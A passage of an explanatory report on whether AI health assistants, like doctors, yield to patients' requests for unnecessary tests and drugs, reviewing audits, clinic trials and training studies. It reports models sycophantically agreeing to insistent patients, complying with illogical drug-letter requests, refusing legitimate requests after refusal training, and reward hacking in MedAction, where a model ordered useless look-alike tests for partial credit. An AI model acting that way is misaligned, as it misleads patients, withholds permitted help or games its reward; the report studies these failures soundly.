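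But these numbers measure different things, and even the closest comparison depends on which figure for doctors is used. The models in SycoEval-EM agreed to an opioid for back pain in 27% of conversations. Among doctors who watched a patient ask for oxycodone, 20% would have prescribed it and 66% would have prescribed some opioid. The models look easier to sway than the doctors by the first figure, but much firmer by the second.

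Neither comparison is fair. The patient in the film had symptoms of sciatica, for which a strong painkiller is easier to justify than for a simple strain. That patient made one indirect request, while the simulated patient kept asking over ten exchanges, which should raise the models' rate. But the models had the guideline in their instructions, which should lower it. The doctors answered more than a decade ago, and attitudes to opioids have since become stricter.

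The averages also represent different groups. The doctors were a sample of people who treat patients, while the 36% gives 19 models equal weight, even though one popular chatbot may have more users than most of the others combined. Acquiescence ranged from 0% to 100% across the models, so the average depends heavily on which ones the researchers happened to include, and a patient's chance of getting a firm answer depends mainly on which assistant they use.

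None of these studies directly compared doctors with current assistants. That would mean giving both the same case, with and without a request from the patient, and scoring their responses in the same way.

Even if doctors and assistants agreed to insistent patients' requests equally often, patients could get a yes more easily from an assistant. A patient whose doctor refuses a scan has to make another appointment to ask again, but can start a new conversation with an assistant in seconds. If each conversation had an independent 52% chance of ending in agreement, as GPT-5's did for the CT scan, 77% of patients would get a yes within two conversations and 89% within three. An assistant used at home usually can't order the scan, but the patient can take its answer to a doctor who can.

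## What happens in clinics and among patients who use assistants

In an audit, nobody receives the test or drug that a model recommends. Whether assistants add to unnecessary care in practice depends on what health workers and patients do with the advice. The evidence about health workers is much better than the evidence about patients.

### A second opinion for Nigerian health workers

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 660 patient visits at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker with a three-year diploma saw each patient first and wrote a care plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker revised it. A doctor then examined the patient independently, provided the treatment, and later rated both versions of the worker's plan under neutral labels. The researchers also tested patients for malaria,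 urinary tract infection and anemia if they had relevant symptoms, so the study didn't rely only on doctors' opinions.

After reading the AI's comments, workers changed the prescriptions in 54% of plans and the tests in 33%.

| Workers' plans | Before AI feedback | After AI feedback | Doctors' own plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omit a drug the patient needs | 38.3% | 35.8% | – |
| Include a wrong or unnecessary drug | 20.8% | 21.2% | – |
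| Useless tests per 100 patients | 8.0 | 10.2 | – |
| Order a malaria test | 54.4% | 50.4% | 24.0% |
| Order a urinary infection test | 7.6% | 11.6% | 4.0% |
| Order an anemia test | 9.1% | 14.5% | 4.5% |

According to the doctors' ratings, the feedback didn't make diagnoses more accurate. It slightly reduced the number of missing drugs and had no clear effect on unnecessary ones. Useless tests rose by about a quarter, although that was only two extra tests per 100 patients.

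The effect on testing differed by disease. Workers were testing more than half of patients for malaria in the dry season, when only 2.6% had it. The AI feedback led them to drop 31 of these tests, 30 of which would have been negative. In the other case, the AI had advised confirming malaria before treating it, but the worker deleted the test and kept the drug. The feedback led workers to add 42 tests for anemia and urinary infections, only two of which were positive. At around 50 cents each, a few extra tests may be worth the money. But only 3.7% of the added anemia tests were positive, compared with 11% when the researchers tested patients with a broad list of symptoms, so the AI was not good at choosing which patients to test.

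These effects are much smaller than the excess in the NEJM AI cost study, where models wrote whole plans. In Nigeria, the researchers had designed the AI's instructions to avoid excessive laboratory testing, and workers followed only about a third of its suggestions. However, the workers were not good at rejecting bad suggestions. About 53% of the AI's suggestions on laboratory tests would have moved the plan further from the doctor's, and the share was the same among those the workers adopted.

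Workers nevertheless liked the feedback and said it helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. Senior doctors who read the notes for 59 selected patients also preferred the plans written with AI help. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Training the assistant on the workers' approval would have rewarded the useless tests along with the good advice.

The health workers did not treat anyone in this study, so no patient could press them for a drug and the clinic earned nothing from their treatment plans. Abaluck and colleagues note that this may have made overtreatment look rarer than it is. It also means the study can't show whether an assistant helps a health worker refuse a patient's request.

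### Real prescriptions in Kenya

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested an assistant called AI Consult in ordinary care. The tool reads the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the clinician with a warning, for example about an unnecessary antibiotic. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits and compared those to clinicians who had the tool with those to clinicians who did not. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool used.

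Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. These clinicians also prescribed inappropriate drugs less often. The reviewers gave the lowest score to an antibiotic prescribed without any reason, so the treatment errors include some overuse.

Clinicians with the tool made 10% fewer "investigation errors", but this measure counted only missing tests. A clinician who ordered an unjustified blood count got a middling score, which did not count as an error. Reviewers could record unjustified tests separately, and no type of failure they recorded was more common among clinicians with the tool. This is some evidence against a large rise in overtesting.

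Social pressure also affected when Penda's tool gives feedback. Penda first considered giving it when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often told the patient what would happen next and found it uncomfortable to change course. Penda therefore moved the feedback earlier, to when the clinician finishes typing each part of the notes.

A later randomized trial at Penda gives stronger evidence. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025. Expert reviewers were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the clinician had the tool. But patients did not clearly recover better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the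 tool and 2.0% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The tool did not noticeably change how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics for fever: 76% of feverish patients received them with the tool and 79% without it. But across all patients, spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, which cost 4 cents per patient to run. Agweyu and colleagues did not plan this cost analysis in advance, and they point out that clinicians may have chosen cheaper antibiotics instead of prescribing fewer. The trial measured drugs more thoroughly than tests, so it provides little evidence about overtesting.

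Patients in the trial never saw the tool, and they were equally satisfied whether or not their clinician used it. In the earlier Kenyan study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate drugs went on to seek care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data, and the two groups may have had different illnesses. But if the difference is real, some patients may go elsewhere for unnecessary drugs when a clinic stops giving them out.

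Together, the African studies show that an assistant can change many decisions without causing a large increase in unnecessary care. The clinicians had less training than doctors, and both Kenyan studies used GPT-4o, which is no longer a leading model. In each study, the assistant reviewed a health worker's decisions and had no direct contact with the patient. A chatbot that a patient consults at home has no clinician's notes to work from.

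### When patients consult the chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. The researchers assigned participants to use either one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a web search or their own knowledge. Participants read medical scenarios, imagined being the patient, and chose what to do on a five-point scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

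People with a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than people without one. Overall, participants were right about 43% of the time. The results for errors in each direction were:

- **Overestimates of urgency:** People who used GPT-4o or Llama 3 chose slightly more urgent care than the comparison group, but the difference was not statistically significant.
- **Underestimates of urgency:** People in all four groups tended to choose care that was less urgent than they needed.

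This is evidence against the idea that chatbots send many people to the doctor unnecessarily. It isn't conclusive, because the participants weren't ill and the models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues warn that developers may have an incentive to make chatbots too cautious, and say that health services should watch for "spurious requests".

The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when researchers gave them the full scenario, but participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. Participants often left out important facts, and they struggled to choose among the possibilities the chatbot offered. Some asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot discussed.

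One scenario involved a sudden, severe headache from bleeding around the brain, which requires emergency care. Two participants described it in similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) reports that the participant sent to the emergency room had called it "the worst headache I've ever had".

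The researchers also repeated the trial with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients made better decisions than the real people, and their results poorly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. Most audits of how assistants respond to insistent patients use simulated patients, so real patients might get different answers from the same assistants.

### ChatGPT Health and the level of care

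OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, researchers tested it with 60 scenarios ranging from minor problems to emergencies. They varied details such as the patient's race, access to care, and whether someone played down the symptoms, for a total of 960 conversations. Three doctors had used guidelines to decide how urgent each case was.

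ChatGPT Health made frequent errors in both directions. Medical Economics reports the following rates:

- **Overestimates of urgency:** It recommended seeing a doctor in nearly 65% of nonurgent cases, in which home care would have been enough.
- **Underestimates of urgency:** It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies.

It handled obvious emergencies such as strokes well. But in one asthma case, it noticed early signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting.

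Both kinds of error could come from a chatbot's tendency to tell everyone to see a doctor soon, which is too cautious for minor problems and not cautious enough for emergencies. This would explain why ChatGPT Health did best on cases of medium urgency. The tendency would add visits that patients hadn't asked for, so it wouldn't be sycophancy.

ChatGPT Health did respond to social pressure, though. Particle.news' *Independent Study Finds ChatGPT Health Frequently Mis-Triages Emergencies*, a short summary by a news aggregator, says ChatGPT Health was nearly 12 times more likely to downplay symptoms after input from simulated family or friends. Without the underlying rates, this ratio doesn't show how many recommendations changed. But the effect is in the same direction as in the sleep apnea study, in which chatbots dropped referrals when patients played down their symptoms.

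The effect of these error rates on health services depends on how many users have minor problems and how many have emergencies. Suppose that, out of 1,000 users, 900 have problems they could treat at home and 20 have emergencies. At the rates in the study, ChatGPT Health would recommend about 585 unnecessary visits and fail to send about 10 people to emergency care. The researchers wrote many of their cases to be challenging, so the rates may be lower in ordinary use. According to Riddle, OpenAI objected that the study didn't reflect how people use ChatGPT.

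The 585 recommendations would also lead to fewer than 585 extra visits, because some of these people would ignore the advice and others would have seen a doctor anyway. Neither the Oxford trial nor the Mount Sinai study followed real patients to count the extra visits.

### Requests that begin with a chatbot

Chatbots could also increase unnecessary care by leading more patients to ask for it, but nobody appears to have counted how often this happens. There are anecdotes, such as the urologist's patient who arrived wanting to discuss an unsuitable procedure, and surveys about related questions.

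Tebra, which sells software to medical practices, surveyed 211 US healthcare providers. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT is showing up in patient appointments, healthcare providers report* says 38% of them reported that patients regularly bring ChatGPT summaries to appointments. In the same survey, 44% said patients' use of ChatGPT added confusion to appointments. The published figures don't show how many of these patients asked for a test or drug, let alone an unnecessary one.

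Zocdoc, a company that helps patients book appointments, reported more positive findings in *The Health Secret 1 in 5 Patients Keep From Their Doctors*. Nearly eight in ten providers said that patients who had used AI tended to ask more thoughtful questions. Both companies have a commercial interest in how patients and doctors use technology, so their surveys are weak evidence about whether the technology improves care. But a thoughtful question can reduce unnecessary care, as it did in the Chinese antibiotics experiment. A chatbot could prompt patients to ask whether they really need a treatment, as well as to ask for a scan.

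Doctors may not know when a chatbot prompted a patient's request. TechTarget's *Can docs integrate AI chatbots into the patient-provider relationship?* cites Zocdoc's finding that 39% of patients fear their doctor will judge them for using AI. A survey of doctors would miss chatbot-prompted requests from patients who don't mention using one.

Chatbots might also affect care after a test. In a KFF poll cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration*, 19% of US adults said they use AI to interpret laboratory results or other medical tests. Nearly half of doctors strongly oppose patients using AI to interpret radiology or pathology results without a physician, according to AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results*. If the woman with migraine had her scan and the report mentioned a few pale spots,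 a chatbot might explain that they are usually harmless, or it might list serious causes and set off a cascade. These surveys don't show which happens more often.

### Visits saved and visits added

A chatbot can also reduce care by answering a worry. Most of the evidence for this is self-reported, such as Gallup respondents saying they had skipped a visit. The survey respondents' reasons for using AI make this plausible. About 3 in 10 did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, and about 4 in 10 wanted help outside normal business hours, according to The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026). A chatbot may have saved some of these people a visit, but others couldn't have afforded one anyway.

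Other polls differ widely on how often chatbots take the place of professional care. TechTarget cites a survey in which 15% of insured adults had acted on AI medical advice without first consulting a doctor. In an Ohio State University poll reported in Pain News Network's *Patients Are Becoming Less Open to AI in Healthcare*, 51% of adults had used AI to help with important health decisions without consulting a professional. That is more than the share who used chatbots for health at all in KFF's June survey, so the polls must differ in wording or samples.

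Chatbots have not obviously replaced doctors in the US. PBS reports that about 8 in 10 adults sought health information from a professional in the past year, and about 3 in 10 from AI tools. But many people use both, and these totals would barely change if chatbots added or removed a few visits in every hundred.

A skipped visit isn't always a benefit, either, because the person may have an illness like the asthma case that ChatGPT Health misjudged.

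No published study appears to link individual people's use of chatbots to their later visits, tests and bills. Insurers and technology companies may make claims about costs, but both have a financial interest in the answer, since an insurer can blame AI for higher premiums and a company selling an assistant can advertise that it prevents visits. Such claims deserve little weight unless they are backed by a comparison of similar people who did and didn't use the assistant.

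### How a study could measure amplification

The simplest approach would be to compare the medical bills of people who use chatbots with those of people who don't. This would probably be misleading, because people often consult a chatbot when they are ill or worried, and those people would get more care anyway. A convincing study needs three things:

1. **A comparison group.** Researchers can't stop people from using free chatbots, but they can randomly encourage some of them, for example by offering a free subscription and a reminder to use it for health questions. They would then compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, whether or not they used it.
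2. **Linked records.** The study must connect each person's chatbot use, with their consent, to their visits, tests, prescriptions and bills. The records should cover every clinic and pharmacy, or a patient who was refused a drug and got it elsewhere would look like a success. They should also cover several months, to include cascades.
3. **A measure of need.** Researchers should record symptoms and warning signs from everyone who develops a headache, including those who never see a doctor. Clinicians who don't know which group a person was in could then judge which scans were unnecessary and which people missed a scan they needed.

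Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 10% of people with headaches get an unnecessary scan, and using a chatbot raises this to 12%. If everyone in one group used a chatbot and nobody in the other did, researchers would need about 3,800 people with headaches in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the encouragement raised chatbot use by only 30 percentage points, the difference between the groups would shrink to 0.6 points, and each group would need about 40,000 people.

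Even this study would not show whether sycophancy was responsible. To test that, an AI company could randomly give users one of two versions of its assistant, identical except that one had further training to resist giving in to users' wishes. If users of the ordinary version had more unnecessary scans, sycophancy would be the likely cause. This comparison would also avoid low uptake, because people in both groups would already be using the assistant. Outside researchers would need the company's cooperation to run it.

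Clinics could start much more simply, by asking every patient what they have looked at online and what they have heard from AI. Douglas Spotts, a family doctor in Pennsylvania, told TechTarget that he asks his patients this. If clinics also recorded any request for a test or drug, researchers could at least count how many unnecessary requests began with a chatbot. They still wouldn't know how many of those patients would have asked anyway.

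## What has been tried to make doctors and assistants hold back

Trials of ways to reduce unnecessary care can also show what causes it. If doctors prescribe fewer useless drugs once they have to justify each one in writing, the ease of prescribing was probably part of the problem. But a remedy can work without removing the cause, as aspirin does for a headache.

### Written reasons and comparison with colleagues

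*Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the plan for a large US trial, argues that teaching doctors guidelines they already know does little, and proposes methods from psychology instead. The trial measured how often 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles prescribed antibiotics for colds, acute bronchitis and flu, which don't normally require them.

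Every clinician received education about the guidelines. The researchers then randomly assigned practices to between zero and three interventions for 18 months:

- **Suggested alternatives:** the electronic record offered treatments other than antibiotics.
- **Written justification:** the record asked the clinician to type a reason for the antibiotic, which stayed in the patient's file.
- **Peer comparison:** a monthly email compared the clinician's rate of inappropriate prescribing with the rates of the colleagues who had the lowest.

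CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship* covers the year after the interventions stopped. The last column below comes from that follow-up, which used a slightly different statistical model.

| Intervention | Inappropriate prescribing at the start | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with no intervention | One year after it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (education only) | 24.1% | 13.1% | – | 11.8% |
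| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 8.8% |
| Written justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points | 10.2% |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points | 6.3% |

Prescribing fell by 11 percentage points even without an intervention. The education, the knowledge of being in a study and a long-term decline in prescribing may all have contributed. Written justification and peer comparison reduced prescribing further, although neither taught clinicians anything new about when antibiotics work. Patients presumably wanted antibiotics as much as before, so some of the overprescribing must have come from clinicians who could refuse once they had more reason to.

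Requiring clinicians to justify a decision in writing makes it slower to agree to a request and lets colleagues read the reason. This fits the Swedish survey, in which a patient's request had almost no effect when the useless practice took a lot of the doctor's time. Peer comparison ranks clinicians higher for holding back, unlike star ratings, which tend to favor those who prescribe antibiotics.

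The effect of written justification mostly disappeared within a year after the prompts stopped. Clinicians are unlikely to have forgotten the guidelines so quickly, so the prompts had probably worked by changing their incentives. Only the peer comparison group still prescribed significantly less than the group with no intervention. The researchers suggest that clinicians soon notice when a prompt stops appearing, while peer comparison may have made careful prescribing part of how they see themselves as professionals.

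*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, a smaller pilot of the same three interventions, reports that the antibiotic prescribing rate for these illnesses fell from 24.7% to 5.2%, but the researchers couldn't attribute the fall to any of the three. Clinicians can also lower this rate by recording a cold as a sinus infection, for which an antibiotic is easier to defend. Relabeling can't explain the whole fall, though, because prescribing for all respiratory infections together dropped from 38.7% to 24.2%.

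*Comparative Effects of Antimicrobial Stewardship Interventions on Pediatric Antibiotic Prescribing*, a review of randomized trials in children, found that holding prescribers accountable and giving them feedback reduced inappropriate prescribing more consistently than communication-based programs or stand-alone digital tools did.

### Public promises and warnings about harm

Another trial tested whether doctors would keep a public promise. At eight primary care clinics, researchers invited 81 clinicians to commit in writing to three Choosing Wisely recommendations for older patients. The recommendations were to avoid using drugs to control blood sugar very tightly in diabetes, prescribing sedatives for insomnia or anxiety, and screening for prostate cancer with prostate-specific antigen (PSA) tests. Clinics put up posters with photographs of those who had signed. The clinicians received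 weekly emails suggesting alternatives, and patients received leaflets before their visits.

The 8,030 patients, whose average age was 75, used a low-value service in 20.5% of months without the program and 16.0% of months with it. After statistical adjustment, the program lowered the odds of using one by 21%, with a margin of error from 3% to 35%. None of the three services had a statistically significant drop in use on its own. During the program, clinicians were more likely to reduce or stop diabetes drugs, but no more likely to reduce or stop sedatives.

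Because the program combined several measures, the trial can't show how much the promise itself mattered. The leaflets may have led patients to ask for less, or the emails may have reminded clinicians what else to offer. The results cover only the period when the program was running.

Researchers in Chicago did check whether a similar effect lasted. *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability* (2024) describes a trial with 371 clinicians at 60 practices. Messages in the electronic record warned of the harms of unnecessary care and appealed to clinicians' concern for their reputation. According to I.M. Matters' *Decision support intervention for clinicians helped decrease low-value care* (2024), PSA testing, urine testing without a specified reason and overtreatment of diabetes all fell more than with education alone.

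HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that a year after the messages stopped, their effect on urine testing remained but their effect on PSA testing had disappeared. Patients may ask for PSA tests and sedatives more often than for urine tests, which would make those services harder to cut permanently, but this is only a guess.

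### A prescription to use later

A doctor can also write a delayed prescription, which usually keeps patients satisfied. *Delayed antibiotic prescribing for respiratory tract infections* pooled data on individual patients from trials and observational studies. Patients with a delayed prescription had no more complications than those who got antibiotics immediately. Compared with patients who got no prescription, they had similar symptoms but were slightly more satisfied and probably returned to the doctor less often.

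Delaying an antibiotic prescription may reduce consultations even after the illness has passed. In one trial in *Systematic review of patient-oriented interventions to reduce unnecessary use of antibiotics*, the re-consultation figure was 57% after a delayed prescription and 79% after an immediate one. In another trial, the figures were 63% and 83%, while a third found no clear difference. The evidence on later visits is narrow, however. *Effects of antibiotic prescribing for respiratory tract infection on future consultations* found three randomized trials, all by the same group of UK researchers.

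These results suggest that many patients who want an antibiotic mainly want to know that they can get one if they get worse. An assistant could reassure the woman with migraine in a similar way, by telling her which changes in her headaches would justify a scan and suggesting that she see her doctor again if treatment hasn't helped after a couple of months.

### Giving a model permission to refuse

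For assistants, the clearest trial of a remedy involved false claims about drugs. Many drugs have both a generic name and a brand name, such as acetaminophen and Tylenol. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models to write a persuasive letter saying that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic version instead. The request made no sense because both names refer to the same drug. The models had matched the names almost perfectly in earlier tests, so they had the knowledge to see the problem.

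The researchers made the request for 50 drugs. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied every time. The smaller of two Llama 3 models complied 47 times, and even the larger one refused only 21 times.

The researchers then told the models that they could refuse. After this change alone, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused more than 60% of the requests, but the Llama models' responses hardly changed. When the researchers also told the models to recall how the two names were related, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and correctly explained why in 94% of cases. The larger Llama model refused 92% of the requests, and GPT-4o-mini refused 62%. The smallest model often refused without giving the right reason.

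Prompts like these are hard to use widely because someone has to anticipate which fact the model should recall. Chen and colleagues therefore further trained two of the models on 300 examples of good refusals. They tested the models on cancer drugs not in the examples and on 20 legitimate requests, including some based on real drug recalls.

| Model | Refused false requests before training | Refused false requests after training | Refused with the correct reason after training | Complied with legitimate requests after training |
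|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 100% | 79% | 15 of 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 99% | 70% | 12 of 20 |

The training also carried over to false requests about singers, writers and places, and the models' scores on ten general and medical tests barely changed. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training did not cause excessive refusal, noting that the models explained their refusals. But one model turned down 5 of the 20 legitimate requests and the other turned down 8, though the true rates are uncertain with so few cases. A model that won't help announce a real drug recall could also do harm.

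The models could already recognize the drug names, so a lack of information can't explain why they complied. But the experiment doesn't show that approval training was the cause, because the researchers added examples of refusal without removing or changing the earlier rewards. The models are also obsolete, and the experiment made each request only once and didn't involve frightened patients.

Instructions have had mixed results in other tests. Asking for parsimonious plans removed most of the excess cost in the *NEJM AI* study, but many models still yielded to a patient who kept insisting, even when their instructions included the guideline.

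### Tying scans to a guideline

An older approach has the model match the patient to a guideline topic and takes the recommendation from the guideline. *Evidence Is All You Need* (Yao, Chae and colleagues, 2024) used the American College of Radiology's criteria, which then covered 224 diagnostic imaging topics. A model read a one-line description of a patient and chose the best-fitting topic. An ordinary computer program then looked up which scan, if any, the criteria recommended for that topic.

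Having the model choose a topic and then looking up the scan in a table was much more accurate than asking the model directly which scan to order, and it reduced both unnecessary and missed scans. It might also resist pressure better, since a patient's pleading can't change the table. But the patient could still influence which topic the model chooses, for example by calling an ordinary migraine the worst headache of her life.

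The researchers also compared models with the doctors who had treated patients in 141 real emergency cases. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ordered 1.74 scans per case and the doctors 1.40, with similar accuracy. The model's rate of missed scans was 13.7% and the doctors' was 6.0%, though the difference could be due to chance. Llama 3 ordered more scans, 2.00 per case, and missed significantly more of the needed ones (22.2%).

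In a randomized experiment, medical students and emergency medicine residents ordered scans for 50 simulated patients, with the model's guideline-based recommendation available for half of them. Their accuracy rose from 15.8% to 25.0% with the recommendations. The rates of unnecessary and missed scans did not change significantly, so the improvement probably came mostly from choosing the right type of scan.

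### Changing what training rewards

Developers can also change the reward itself. In *MedAction*, Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned 2,896 published case reports into simulated patients. A model sees the patient's initial complaint, orders tests, receives the results and eventually makes a diagnosis, without having to please anyone.

In the version that used reinforcement learning, the model received the largest reward for a correct diagnosis. It received a smaller, capped reward for ordering tests that appeared in the original case report, but only if its leading diagnosis did not then move further from the truth. It received a small penalty for ordering the same test again under another name. The researchers used Medicare prices to estimate the cost of the tests on 100 cases of rare disease. The last column is calculated from their figures.

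| Model | Correct diagnoses | Test cost per case | Test cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before this training | 46% | $841 | about $1,830 |
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 62% | $1,162 | about $1,870 |
| Qwen3.5-27B after this training | 70% | $1,011 | about $1,440 |

The trained model was more accurate than o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, and its tests cost about 13% less. However, it spent 20% more on tests than it had before training, because it investigated each case for longer. The reward didn't include the price of tests, so the training taught the model to use tests better rather than to save money.

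The evidence of improvement is more direct for a smaller model trained on examples of good diagnostic work. A clinician who didn't know which model had ordered each test judged 49.1% of the model's tests redundant before training and 18.4% after, compared with 35.8% for o3-mini.

Choosing the reward was difficult. When the researchers gave partial credit for tests that resembled the right ones, the model learned to order similar tests that did not help with the diagnosis. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct diagnoses, it settled on wrong diseases in the right organ system. Rewarding medical accuracy can therefore encourage unwanted behavior, as rewarding approval can.

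Hsu and colleagues show that the choice of reward affects which tests a model orders. They did not compare their reward with one based on approval, so their study does not show that approval training causes overtesting. Every patient had a disease, as in Microsoft's study of difficult cases, so the model never had to decide that someone needed no tests.

### The danger of holding back too much

An assistant trained to refuse may withhold care that people need. In the experiment with actors who described major depression, asking for medication made acceptable care much more likely. Patients would lose this benefit if an assistant were trained to discount their requests. The assistant might also mistake a reasonable preference, such as a wish for a gentler treatment, for pressure it should resist.

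An insurer, or a clinic that receives a fixed payment per patient, saves money when people get less care, so it could use an assistant that discourages useful and useless tests alike and describe this as a cure for sycophancy. A patient couldn't tell from one conversation whether the assistant was discouraging only useless tests. In the Chinese experiments, doctors prescribed more when their hospital profited from the drug, and the opposite incentive could distort advice too.

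Researchers can measure both unnecessary recommendations and missed needs before and after a change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training cuts an assistant's rate of recommending scans from 20% to 5% among people who don't need one, and from 98% to 90% among people who do. If 10 of 1,000 people with headaches need a scan, the assistant would recommend about 150 fewer unnecessary scans and miss about one more needed scan. People can disagree about whether that is a good trade, but they can't judge it if the company publishes only the number of scans avoided.

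Studies of doctors don't always measure both overtreatment and undertreatment. The main measure in the Boston and Los Angeles trial covered only illnesses for which antibiotics were inappropriate, so it couldn't show whether clinicians also withheld antibiotics from patients who needed them. The research on delayed prescriptions did count complications, which is a large part of why its results are reassuring.

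The assistant can also explain its reasons. If it tells the woman that a scan is unlikely to help because her headaches haven't changed in years, she can reply that they have become more frequent since the spring. If it recommends a cheaper option partly because of the price, it should say so and let her decide whether the price matters. Explanations are not enough protection, because a model can give fluent medical reasons for a refusal that its owner wanted for financial reasons, so someone who doesn't gain from the refusals needs to measure the error rates.
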